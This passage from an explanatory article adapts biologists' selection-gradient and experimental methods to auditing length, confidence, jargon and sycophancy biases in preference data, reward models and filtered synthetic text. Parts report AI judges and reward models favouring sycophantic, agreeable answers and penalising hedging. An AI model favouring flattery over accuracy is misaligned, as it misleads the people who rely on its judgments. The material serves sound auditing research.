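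Hiding the labels from the scorer doesn't prevent this, since the scorer can still judge which answer is better. Using different models for labeling and scoring helps, as does counting features where possible. An auditor can also test the scorer on answers that differ only in accuracy. If its confidence ratings also differ, the scores are contaminated.

### Causes shared by traits and success

A plant in rich soil may grow taller and also set more seed. A regression of seed number on height would then show selection for height, even if taller plants set no more seed than shorter ones in the same soil. The biologist Mark Rausher made this argument in 1992 and called the problem environmental covariance. Kruuk, Merilä and Sheldon write in *When environmental variation short-circuits natural selection* that it can frequently lead researchers to overestimate selection. *Evolutionary stasis of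 a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* describes a check, based on Rausher's idea, that compares a gradient calculated from genetic differences with one calculated from environmental differences. If the two differ, something unmeasured is probably affecting both the trait and fitness.

In preference data, the equivalent of rich soil is a strong generating model, whose answers may be better, longer and more confident all at once. Suppose every pair sets a strong model against a weak one. The strong model's answers average 100 words longer, and each model's lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words. Labelers ignore length and pick the strong model's answer 70% of the time because its reasoning is better. Winners are then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 words longer on average, so S is 20 words. The variance in P is ½(100² + 2 × 50²) = 7,500. The gradient is therefore 20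 / 7,500, or about 0.0027 per word and 0.23 per standard deviation, even though length has no effect on the choice.

Soil can affect a plant's seed number without changing any trait a biologist could measure on the plant, but labelers who don't know which model wrote an answer can react only to the answer itself, apart from incidental cues such as its loading time. A complete list of text traits would therefore solve the problem. The generating model still matters because real lists leave out things like the quality of the reasoning.

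The auditor can give each generating model its own coefficient, as the Arena leaderboard does, or compare answers from a single model. Either would reduce length's gradient to zero in the example, but the auditor could then no longer tell whether labelers like any style that a model uses in all its answers. Traits can also share a cause among one model's answers. On one attempt, the model may find the right approach early and then explain it at length and with confidence. Svensson describes the same problem in animals, where males in good condition both grow long tails and attract mates, and suggests including condition in the regression where researchers can measure it.

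Dobson and colleagues propose comparing gradients between and within individuals, which can also show where a shared cause is operating. Their multi-response model treats the trait and fitness as two outcomes and estimates their covariance at each level. Dividing that covariance by the trait's variance at the same level gives the gradient there. The ordinary gradient is the average of these gradients, weighted by each level's share of the trait's variance. In the example with two models, two-thirds of the variance in length lies between the models, where the gradient is 0.004 per word, and one-third lies within them, where it is zero. The weighted average is the misleading 0.0027.

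Dobson and colleagues tried this on red deer from the Scottish island of Rum, where males regrow their antlers every year. In the ordinary regression, antler weight had a gradient of 0.51 on the number of calves a male sired. The gradient was 0.64 between males and 0.46 within the same male across years. The last two estimates are close enough to suggest that heavy antlers really do help males sire calves.

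Dobson and colleagues used a pedigree to divide the differences between males into genetic ones, with a gradient of 0.11, and lasting environmental ones, with a gradient of 0.94. The genetic estimate was not clearly different from zero. Perhaps heavy antlers help, but the genes for them also have some other, harmful effect. Or perhaps antlers don't matter, and males with good winter feeding grounds have both heavier antlers and more calves. We can't tell from the data which is right. So it is encouraging when the gradients between and within generating models agree, but a shared cause could still be affecting both.

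### When one trait causes another

The regression estimates what happens when one trait changes and the others stay the same. If one trait causes another, that may not be what the developer wants to know.

Arnold's example was snakes, which swallow their prey whole. A longer jaw may let a snake swallow larger prey, which may help it survive. Arnold proposed measuring the two steps separately and multiplying them. If an increase of one standard deviation in jaw length raises swallowing ability by 0.5 standard deviations, and an increase of one standard deviation in swallowing ability raises relative fitness by 0.4, the jaw's effect on fitness is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But if a researcher puts both traits into the same regression, and jaw length affects fitness only through swallowing ability, the gradient for jaw length will be zero.

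Detail and length can be related in a similar way, because explaining more usually takes more words. Suppose labelers reward detail with a gradient of 0.40 and penalize length with a gradient of −0.20, and each standard deviation of added detail adds 0.6 standard deviations of length. Then:

- The direct effect of detail is 0.40. It applies if the writer adds detail and cuts other words to keep the length the same.
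- The total effect is 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.28. It applies if the writer adds detail and lets the answer grow.

The direct effect describes labelers' taste. The total effect is more useful to a developer who plans to ask the policy for more detail without limiting its length. An auditor can estimate the total effect by leaving length out of the regression, as long as nothing else causes both detail and length.

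An auditor can easily misread a zero gradient. Labelers who want informative answers may judge them by length. If detail influences these labelers only by making answers longer, the regression assigns the whole gradient to length and none to detail. The auditor would then call detail a hitchhiker, even though adding detail would help an answer win.

Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) discuss path analysis, in which the researcher first draws arrows for what causes what and then estimates the strength of each arrow. They mention systems ordered in time, where an early trait may cause a later one. Answers are ordered too, and one that opens by promising five examples will probably run long. But the researcher can't tell from the data alone which arrows to draw, because, as Zoh and colleagues point out, the correlations are the same whether one trait causes the other or some third factor causes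 both. The researcher also needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that padding adds words without adding detail.

### Traits too closely correlated to separate

*In search of the best methods for multivariate selection analysis* (Morrissey, 2014) describes the same problem as in mouse-ear cress, this time in Soay sheep, which live wild on the Scottish island of Hirta. In most years the regression worked well. Lambs with more mass and longer legs survived the winter better, and the gradients attributed this mainly to mass. Longer horns appeared to be a slight disadvantage once mass was held fixed.

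In years when the population crashed, Morrissey had data on only 281 male and 117 female lambs. Heavier lambs and those with longer legs and horns clearly survived better, but the regression could not reliably attribute the advantage to any one trait. Morrissey warns against concluding that there was no selection just because no gradient is significant. An audit could likewise find no significant gradient for length or detail despite a strong preference for long, detailed answers.

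The data may still be informative about the two traits together. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.95, the regression estimates the sum of their gradients about six times as precisely as the difference between them. The auditor can report that labelers reward some combination of the two without specifying how much each contributes.

Morrissey also tried methods that shrink unstable gradients toward zero. Ridge regression tends to spread an effect across correlated traits, while the lasso often keeps one trait and sets the others to zero. Both identified mass as beneficial in crash years. But both are designed to predict well, so the trait the lasso keeps isn't necessarily the one that matters. Principal components did worse, because they suggested that bigger lambs did better all round and hid the roles of mass and horns that ordinary regression had revealed.

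Noise in the gradients also exaggerates the total strength of selection, which biologists calculate by squaring the gradients, adding them up and taking the square root. Errors in either direction make the squares larger on average. When the standard errors are as large as the gradients, the total is about 40% too high. An auditor comparing two groups of labelers could therefore mistake the group with fewer labels for the more opinionated one, because its gradients are noisier.

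The regression is especially misleading when traits are correlated and scores are noisy. Suppose labelers reward detail with a gradient of 0.30 and ignore length, the two traits have a correlation of 0.9, and the detail score has a fairly good reliability of 0.8. The regression then estimates a gradient of 0.15 for length and 0.14 for detail. Length gets the slightly larger estimate because a program counted it exactly, while someone had to judge detail, which introduced error.

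### Curved preferences

If labelers' ideal answer is 300 words long, the gradient for length will be positive among candidates averaging 200 words and negative among candidates averaging 400, even though the labelers' taste is the same. A single gradient describes only the slope near the candidates it was measured on, so it can be wrong for a policy that later writes longer answers.

Adding a squared term can reveal the curve, but with preference pairs the auditor has to square each answer's length before taking the difference. Squaring the difference between the lengths gives the same result whichever answer is called A, so it can't help predict which one wins.

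A curve can also appear because the regression omits a trait. McGuigan (2011) describes how this happens in animals. Individuals with extreme values of a trait may carry more harmful mutations, which reduce their fitness in other ways. Intermediate values then look best, even if the trait has no effect on fitness. Similarly, a model's shortest answers may have broken off early, and its longest may be stuck in repetition. Labelers would reject both for being broken, and the auditor would see an apparent preference for medium length.

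Morrissey found another problem with a common summary of curvature, the combination of traits along which fitness curves most. In all four groups of lambs, that combination contrasted mass with leg length. Few lambs are heavy with short legs or light with long ones, so the data provide the least information about that contrast. None of the tests for curvature was significant, and simulations without selection produced the same bias. A preference audit could make the same mistake if it relied on a handful of odd examples to report a complicated taste for answers that are long but lack detail.

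As an alternative, Morrissey prefers projection-pursuit regression, which searches for the combination of traits that best predicts survival and fits a flexible curve along it. For the lambs, the curve was mostly straight. In preference data, a simple plot of win rate against length difference, drawn separately for short and long answers, would catch many of the same problems.

### Are selection gradients causal?

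Biologists have argued since the 1980s about whether a gradient can show that a trait causes success. In *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987), Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw accepted that the regression measures selection in a form useful for predicting evolution. But they argued that unmeasured factors and correlated traits can seriously complicate its interpretation, and that experiments are much better for establishing causes. Svensson recounts that they advised treating every gradient as a provisional hypothesis.

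Michael Wade and Susan Kalisz raised a different objection in 1990, that even a gradient that correctly identifies the target of selection doesn't explain why the trait matters. In Svensson's example, predators might favor small voles while crowding favors large ones, so the gradient for size depends on the surroundings. Labelers may likewise reward length more when they have no time to check the content. An auditor who knew this might change the working conditions instead of correcting the data.

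Alan Grafen complained in 1988 that the method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know what a trait is for. He suggested adding or removing spots on a butterfly's hindwing to learn what the spots are for. Svensson replies that the two questions overlap. Saying that the current number of spots is best means that selection favors the middle of the range, which Lande and Arnold's squared terms can test.

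Arnold had defended the regression in advance, writing that correlational work is "not a poor cousin to experimental analysis". He argued that removing a body part tests an animal that would never occur in nature, whereas evolutionary theory requires knowing the effects of natural variation.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. A developer can predict which traits will be more common among the answers a filter keeps just by knowing how those traits vary with success among similar candidates. But predicting what happens when someone pads the answers, or rewards a policy for a trait, requires knowing what causes an answer to win. The critics are right about this second use, which matters most when a developer wants to correct a bias. Still, a gradient from a careful regression is better evidence than a comparison of averages, because the regression at least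 controls for the other traits that someone scored accurately.

Svensson considers the regression one causal model among many. It assumes that each trait affects fitness directly and that the traits don't cause one another. An auditor who accepts this should decide which traits could cause others before running the regression, and report total effects where the assumption fails.

*Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning in a model that represents traits and selection as points joined by arrows. A trait is directly selected if an arrow runs from it to selection, and indirectly selected if it reaches selection only by causing other traits. Biologists use "indirect selection" more broadly, to include traits that are merely correlated with a target. The regression gives a gradient of zero both to detail that wins votes only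 by adding length and to headings that merely accompany detail. Under the paper's definition, the detail is indirectly selected and the headings are not selected at all.

Dai and colleagues also distinguish a single round of filtering from repeated rounds of selection and reproduction. Repeated rounds leave correlations between traits that a model of a single filter doesn't predict, and an analyst who assumes a single filter may mistake them for one trait causing another. This could affect audits of answers from a model already trained on preferences. If earlier labelers rewarded both length and confidence, the correlation between the two may partly reflect those choices. Dai and colleagues provide a procedure for inferring the history of selection from the latest generation alone, but it assumes that researchers have observed every relevant trait and that the inherited factors behind the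 traits don't influence one another. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model, because the same weights affect length, detail and confidence.

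## Tests that change one trait and hold the rest fixed

An experimenter can change one trait and see whether the choice changes, while an auditor running a regression has to take the traits as they occur, along with everything correlated with them. Malte Andersson ran a classic experiment of this kind on long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya in 1981–82.

Male long-tailed widowbirds have six-inch bodies and tails about 16 inches long, while females have short tails. Darwin had proposed that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them. Showing that long-tailed males get more mates would not have proved this, since those males might also be healthier or hold better territories. Andersson therefore changed the length of males' tails and published the results in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (1982).

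According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, Andersson caught nine groups of four matched males and randomly assigned four treatments within each group. He cut one male's tail about six inches from the base and glued the removed feathers to a second male, making his tail about ten inches longer. He cut a third male's tail and glued it back together at nearly its old length, and gave the fourth only a leg band. Andersson told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he first planned to use banded birds as his only controls, but worried that the cutting and gluing might itself have an effect.

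Before the experiment, the groups had similar numbers of active nests in their territories. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests, and those with shortened tails gained the fewest. The males' rates of display flights and territorial encounters didn't change significantly, and males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did. The difference therefore probably came from the females' choices.

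Random assignment accounts for unmeasured traits, which can distort a regression. When chance decides which males get long tails, the males' health and territories are unrelated to tail length on average. Andersson had only nine males per treatment, so it helps that he matched the birds and counted nests beforehand.

Soubki and colleagues introduce hitchhiking with the widowbird, whose long tail they say accompanies fitness without causing it. Andersson's experiment supports the opposite reading for mating success. Lengthening a male's tail with glued-on feathers brought him more nests, so females were selecting for tail length itself. A glued-on tail is no evidence of a male's quality, and Andersson could not study why females prefer long tails or which males fathered the young. Labelers may likewise select for response length itself, even when the extra words add nothing.

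### Rewriting a response twice

To run this experiment on text, an auditor rewrites a response to change one trait and gives both versions to the same chooser. The test described earlier, in which researchers showed padded answers to AI judges, was a simple case. The chooser can compare two versions of the same response side by side, whereas a female widowbird can't see the same male with a long tail and a short one at once.

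Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a trait on a reward model as an average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, Y(1) is a response with the trait, and Y(0) is the same response without it. Usually only one version exists, so a language model has to write the other. The effect of adding a trait to responses that lack it can differ from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, and Reber and colleagues estimate each separately. A developer worried that a policy will learn to pad its answers mainly needs the effect of adding length.

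Language models rarely change only what the instructions ask for. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos without being asked. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues took movie reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A reward model should be indifferent to whether a review begins with a vowel, so the true effect is about zero. These are the scores for one review:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
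|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The typos caused the whole difference between the original and the rewrite, so comparing those two wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), compares the two rewrites instead. Both have correct spelling, so the estimated effect is zero.

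Suppose the original lacks the trait and scores a. Adding the trait changes the score by t, and the editor's other changes add e, so the rewrite scores a + t + e. A second rewrite removes the trait but keeps the editor's other changes, so it scores a + e. Subtracting the second rewrite's score from the first's leaves t.

This works on average under two assumptions. The editor's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the trait, and their effect on the score must add to the trait's effect without interacting with it. As Reber and colleagues put typos in a larger share of words, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both fell further below zero, while RATE stayed near zero.

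Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and selected movie reviews so that the longer ones were increasingly positive. Length should hardly affect such a classifier, but the comparison of averages showed a growing effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, while the RATE estimate stayed constant near zero.

Comparing average scores on leading reward models gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" reported in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove length bias and other biases from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have begun to penalize complexity.

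RATE can include the effects of other traits in its estimate for the trait being tested, which is a particular problem for length. If an editor adds facts when told to lengthen an answer and removes facts when told to shorten it, the two rewrites differ in detail as well as length. The difference in detail doesn't cancel, so RATE attributes its effect to length. The editor's instructions have to separate the two traits, perhaps by asking for filler and forbidding new facts.

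Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so someone has to read a sample. Automatic checks can catch some failures. *DynaCF* (2026) discards rewrites that share too few words with the original and, in fields such as mathematics, any that lose one of its numbers. For traits such as verbosity, *BiasReducer* (2026) subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite instead of using a second rewrite. Andersson used a similar control when he cut some males' tails and glued them back.

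### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to build pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, with 100 queries for each trait. They gave the pairs to four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human verdict.

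The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority chose it 33.7% of the time, so the models mildly favored length that people disliked. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority, so they were roughly indifferent to jargon, which people disliked. Both the models and people strongly preferred structured answers.

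In the sycophancy comparisons, the AI judges picked the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, people picked it about 50%, and the reward models picked it slightly less often than people. The human figure is consistent with the small effect of agreement in Anthropic's data (at most about 6 points), because with so few pairs the standard error is about 5 points.

Jargon can look rewarded in preference data even though people dislike it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Perhaps jargon in the training data accompanied expertise that labelers valued. But the two sets of pairs also had different prompts and labelers, and the rewrites may have used heavier jargon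 than ordinary answers do. In one rewrite, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a trait more when it is the main difference between two answers.

The length pairs isolate their trait less well. The short answer in the paper's example lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the hormone cortisol, says that people "may" benefit and uses more technical words. The edit changed detail, hedging and jargon as well as length, so people who rejected answers like this one weren't necessarily objecting to the length.

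The human verdicts were noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, on a scale where a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so only about one verdict in six can have been unanimous. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all the traits, but some of that disagreement must reflect uncertainty about what people prefer. For vagueness, the three people giving verdicts were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge.

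### Sounding sure

Confidence is hard to change on its own, because a writer who sounds less sure tends to claim less. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had this problem in an early experiment for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

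This fits the idea that a confident tone makes people less critical, but the instructions also changed the content. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main analysis, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction explained how to make regular gin. Comparing the crowdworkers with the researchers accounts for how many errors each kind of answer contained, but not for how easy those errors were to spot.

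A better design edits the tone of a finished answer. The experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) started with a neutral reply and produced a more detailed version of it. A language model then added hedging or assertive phrases to each, without changing the content or level of detail. The resulting six versions vary detail and confidence separately. The experiment measured changes in readers' beliefs, but an auditor could show the same versions to labelers.

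AI judges do seem to penalize hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored hedged answers to interview questions 0.41 to 1.30 points below confident ones. The content sometimes changed along with the hedging here too. For example, a hedged answer about the candidate's greatest strength mentions "finding efficient solutions", while the confident version is a little more specific and describes breaking problems into smaller parts and applying efficient algorithms.

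*Style over Substance?* (2026) tests hedges separately from boosters, words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly". The researchers had three language models review scientific papers and made small, targeted edits to confident and unconfident versions of each paper. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered the scores from all three models. Removing its boosters lowered the scores from only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to a heavily hedged paper lowered the scores further. These judges penalized hedging much more consistently than they rewarded emphasis, and a single "confidence" score would have hidden that difference. People may react differently, since cautious phrases were almost unrelated to their ratings in PRISM.

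### Changing the user's opinion instead of the response

Sycophancy depends on the prompt as well as the response, so an auditor can test for it by changing only the prompt. This avoids a problem in Sharma and colleagues' test on misconceptions, where the agreeing reply was also more polished than the bare correction.

Researchers already test policies this way. *SWAY* (2026) measures how a model's output shifts when the user expresses the opposite stance while the factual content stays the same. Soubki and colleagues gave a model 512 arithmetic questions, each with two wrong hints, and measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

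The same approach would work on a reward model, except that its scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The auditor therefore needs two fixed replies, one supporting a claim and one disputing it. Suppose the supporting reply leads by 1.5 points when the user believes the claim and by 0.5 when the user doubts it. If agreeing with the user adds s points to either reply, and the supporting reply is otherwise better by q, then

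q + s = 1.5 and q − s = 0.5

so q is 1.0 and s is 0.5. Any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels within each lead, and any difference in polish between the replies goes into q. An auditor could show labelers the same two replies under both prompts and compare how often each reply wins.

### Regression to find candidates, rewriting to test them

Regression can test many traits on one set of labels. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effects of 23 traits this way, while Bharadwaj and colleagues needed a new set of pairs for each of the five they tested. Regression also works on old labels, whereas a rewriting test needs a chooser who can judge new text. An auditor can rerun a reward model or an AI judge but can rarely bring back the original human labelers. A reward model trained on their choices is a poor substitute if it reacts differently from people, as the Skywork-trained models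 did to jargon.

Tests that rewrite text are cheap when a program judges the results. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice. Human judges cost more. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment, or about $300 for three judgments on each of 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, a test can reliably detect a win rate only if it is at least 14 points away from 50%.

For closely correlated traits, however, a rewriting test can need far fewer labels than a regression. Suppose length has a gradient of 0.05 per standard deviation, and a rewrite makes each answer two standard deviations longer. The longer version should win about 55% of the time, and detecting that preference with 80% probability takes about 800 pairs. The regression needed about 16,000 pairs to detect the same gradient when a trait's VIF was 10. Correlations among natural answers don't affect the rewriting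 test, as long as the editor changes only length.

Results from rewriting apply only to the edited texts. An answer stuffed with filler may be unlike anything the policy would write, which is the same objection Arnold raised to removing body parts. Small edits to answers sampled from the current policy are more realistic, though their effects are harder to detect.

Regression is therefore useful for choosing which traits to test. An auditor should test apparent targets, traits whose average rises although their gradient is near zero, and pairs of traits that the regression can't separate. Plausible explanations often fail such tests. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read pairs of responses that a reward model had scored and propose traits that explained the higher score. They then added each trait to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring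 one. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the proposals moved the score in the predicted direction both times. If each edit had raised or lowered the score at random, about 25% would have passed. Some correct proposals may have failed because of bad rewrites.

The test results can be used to estimate the gradients β in S = Pβ. If a rewrite raises a trait by d standard deviations and wins a share p of comparisons with its control, the trait's gradient is roughly (2p − 1) / d. This may overstate the gradient in ordinary pairs, where other differences often decide the winner.

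The auditor described earlier, who never scored substance, found a gradient of 0.18 for length and 0.11 for confidence. Suppose padded answers win half the time, so length's gradient is really zero, and a test on tone gives confidence a gradient of 0.10. Confidence has a correlation of 0.3 with length, so it explains only 0.03 of the 0.21 shift in length. The remaining 0.18 must come from traits the auditor hasn't tested. The next step is to read long and short answers side by side to see what else the long ones have.

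## Filtered synthetic data

A preference pair has one winner and one loser, but a filter can keep any share of the texts. If it keeps a share k, each kept text has a relative fitness of 1/k and each rejected text has 0, so the average is k × 1/k = 1. For example, if a filter keeps a fifth of the candidates, each kept text has a relative fitness of 5. Best-of-n keeps one text in n, so each winner has a relative fitness of n.

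The auditor calculates S and β as before, taking all the candidates, kept and rejected, as the population before selection.

The pass rate, k, limits how far a filter can shift any trait's mean. The variance of relative fitness under the filter is 1/k − 1, and the mean can shift by at most the square root of that variance, measured in the trait's standard deviations. The limit is 1 standard deviation if half the texts pass and 3 if a tenth pass. Biologists call this variance the opportunity for selection, and Moorad describes it as an upper limit on how much a population can adapt.

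Best-of-n keeps one response to every prompt, but a fixed cutoff can change the mix of prompts. Suppose a filter passes 90 of 100 answers to an easy question and 10 of 100 answers to a hard one. The easy answers average 100 words, the hard ones average 300, and the filter does not use length. The average falls from 200 words to 120 because most of the kept answers are to the easy question. An auditor can separate this effect from selection among answers to the same prompt by calculating pass rates and trait averages for each prompt. Prompts whose answers all pass or all fail provide no information about that selection.

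### Why auditors need the rejected texts

If a developer saves only the texts that pass the filter, an auditor can't calculate S, because the average before selection is unknown. The auditor can't run a regression either, because every surviving text has the same relative fitness.

The kept texts can't be used to estimate P either, because selection changes the correlations between traits. Suppose substance and confidence are uncorrelated among the candidates, and a filter adds the two scores and keeps the top tenth. The correlation among the kept texts is about −0.71, because a text with little confidence can pass only if it has a lot of substance, and vice versa. Someone who saw only the kept texts would conclude that the model writes more confidently when it has less substance, although the filter created that pattern.

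Biologists have the same problem with animals and plants that die before anyone can measure them. Weis (2017), in *Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments*, credits Grafen with naming these individuals the invisible fraction. Morrissey (2020), in *Phenotypic selection*, gives the example of an experiment by Mojica and Kelly, who planted monkeyflowers bred for large or small flowers. Among the plants that lived to flower, those with larger flowers produced more seeds. But large-flowered plants matured slowly, and the small-flowered ones were 12 times as likely to flower before drought killed them. In the first year, the small-flowered line averaged 3.66 seeds per plant and the large-flowered line 0.01, so a biologist who measured only flowering plants would have got the direction of selection wrong.

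An auditor can estimate the original averages and P from a random sample of the candidates taken before the filter runs, without needing every rejected text. If nobody saved a sample, but the developer still has the generating model, its settings and the prompts, the auditor can use newly generated responses instead.

Weis suggests a check for cases where the missing individuals can't be recovered. If families with higher survival rates also have different average traits, the deaths probably weren't random with respect to those traits. For synthetic texts, a family could be all the texts written by one model, as long as a log records how many texts from each model passed the filter. The check can reveal a problem but can't measure it well, because models differ in many ways at once.

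### Known rules and judges

When a program applies a written rule, the auditor can read the rule's direct targets from the code. If the rule discards answers over 500 words, length is a direct target but the number of headings isn't. The auditor doesn't need to estimate gradients, but still needs S for every trait, because the code doesn't show which traits correlate with length among the candidates.

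A filter directly selects only for what its rule checks. A program that compares the last line of a mathematics solution with a reference answer, for example, selects for a matching last line. Sound reasoning is desirable, but here it is only a hitchhiking trait. The program will accept a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning and reject a sound one whose answer is in an unexpected format.

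*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, used both a known rule and a judge to make its preference data. In 125,000 pairs, the rule always chose the response from the model Qwen3-32B over the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The rule ignored the text, so every difference between the two models' writing was a hitchhiking trait. As in the earlier example of a strong model paired with a weak one, a regression would still give some of these traits large gradients, which an auditor who didn't know the rule could mistake for a judge's preferences.

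GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models for another 125,000 pairs. Nobody can read the traits it was selecting for from code, so an auditor needs the regression and the rewriting tests described earlier.

A reward model's targets are also unknown, but the auditor can regress its scores on the traits instead of using only the keep-or-drop decision. The decision alone doesn't distinguish a text that barely passed from one that passed easily.

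### How filter strength scales the side effects

Animal breeders measure the strength of a filter by its selection intensity, i, the number of standard deviations by which the average score of the kept individuals exceeds the original mean. Groen Kennisnet's *Selected proportion and selection intensity* defines it as i = S/σ, where S is the difference between those two averages and σ is the standard deviation of the score used for selection.

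If scores follow a normal distribution and the filter keeps everything above a cutoff, i is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share kept. Keeping the top tenth gives 0.1755 / 0.1, or about 1.75, which agrees with the table in Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity*. For best-of-n, i is the average highest score among n random draws. *Selection effects in "normal" populations* describes a program that calculates these averages for breeders who keep the best few of a small group.

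If a trait is linearly related to the score with correlation r, filtering shifts its mean by r × i standard deviations. The last column below shows this shift for r = 0.3.

| Filter | Average score of kept texts (i) | Shift in the correlated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 0.80 |

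If response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and a correlation of 0.3 with the score, best-of-16 makes the kept responses about 53 words longer.

Best-of-16 is about as strong as keeping the top tenth, although it keeps only one response in 16. This is because it keeps one from every group, including groups with no very good response. For the same reason, best-of-10 has an intensity of only 1.54, compared with 1.75 for keeping the top tenth of a large pool.

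In every row, the unwanted shift is 0.3 times the gain in score. Moving from best-of-16 to best-of-4 therefore reduces both the side effect and the improvement by about 42%. To improve the ratio, the developer has to change the score or the candidates so that the correlation falls. The ratio can also change if the relationship isn't linear, for example if the very highest scores go mostly to long answers even though length matters little elsewhere.

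The selection gradients also scale with filter strength. Suppose a regression of the reward model's score on the traits gives coefficients of 0.5 for substance, 0.2 for confidence and zero for length, with all variables in standard deviations. If scores and traits are normally distributed, multiplying these coefficients by i gives gradients for substance and confidence of 0.51 and 0.21 under best-of-4, and 0.88 and 0.35 under best-of-16. The gradient for length stays at zero at any filter strength. But with the correlations from the earlier example, length would still shift by 0.37 standard deviations under best-of-4 and 0.64 under best-of-16.

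These intensities describe selection on the score. A low pass rate doesn't prove that a filter selects strongly on any particular trait, because the filter may reject texts for reasons unrelated to that trait. In an example from Weis, half of the seeds fail to germinate. The gradient for a trait is about 0.80 in absolute value if failure depends almost entirely on that trait, but only about 0.05 if the trait slightly affects each seed's chances. An inconsistent AI judge may likewise discard most of its candidates while barely shifting any trait.

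### Filters in sequence

Developers often start with a check that takes little compute, then run a more compute-intensive one on the texts that pass. Each text's overall relative fitness is the product of its relative fitness at each stage. If a format check passes 40% of texts and a reward model then keeps 25% of those, the final texts have a relative fitness of 2.5 × 4 = 10.

In 1984, Arnold and Michael Wade published a way to divide total selection among successive stages, which they called episodes. The selection differentials add up:

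S(total) = S₁ + S₂

where S₂ compares the final texts with those that reached the second stage. Morrissey's example is the body mass of lambs. Survival through the first winter raised average mass by 0.39 kg, and later differences in survival and breeding added another 0.49 kg, for a total of 0.88 kg.

The gradients don't simply add up, because the first stage changes how much the trait varies. For one trait,

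β(total) = β₁ + (V₁/V₀) × β₂

where V₀ and V₁ are the trait's variances before and after the first stage. For the lambs this is 0.082 + (4.38 / 4.78) × 0.111 = 0.184 per kilogram. With several traits, V₁/V₀ becomes P₀⁻¹P₁, so the auditor needs the trait covariance matrix at each stage.

The total change in a trait can hide strong selection in opposite directions. *Integrating viability and fecundity selection to illuminate the adaptive nature* reports that in one high-altitude garden, plants that flowered later were more likely to survive, but those that flowered earlier produced more seeds. In a text pipeline, a fact checker may reject long answers because they contain more claims that could be wrong, and a judge may then favor the longer answers that remain. If average length falls by 30 words at the first stage and rises by 30 at the second, comparing the original candidates with the final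 texts would show no change in length.

An early filter can also create side effects at a later one. In the example with a correlation of −0.71, the first filter raises both substance and confidence by about 1.24 standard deviations. If a second filter then picks the best of four survivors on substance alone, confidence falls by about half a standard deviation, even though neither filter penalizes it and the two traits were unrelated in the original candidates. An auditor who used the original P for the second stage would wrongly conclude that the second filter penalizes confidence.

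Knowing which stage does most of the selecting is also useful. *The effects of synthetic estrogen exposure on premating and postmating episodes* uses Arnold and Wade's method to split the variance in relative fitness among pipefish, whose males carry the young. Under normal conditions, differences in the number of mates accounted for 96% of this variance in females but only 43% in males. An auditor could calculate the same shares for a pipeline and begin with the stage that could shift traits the most.

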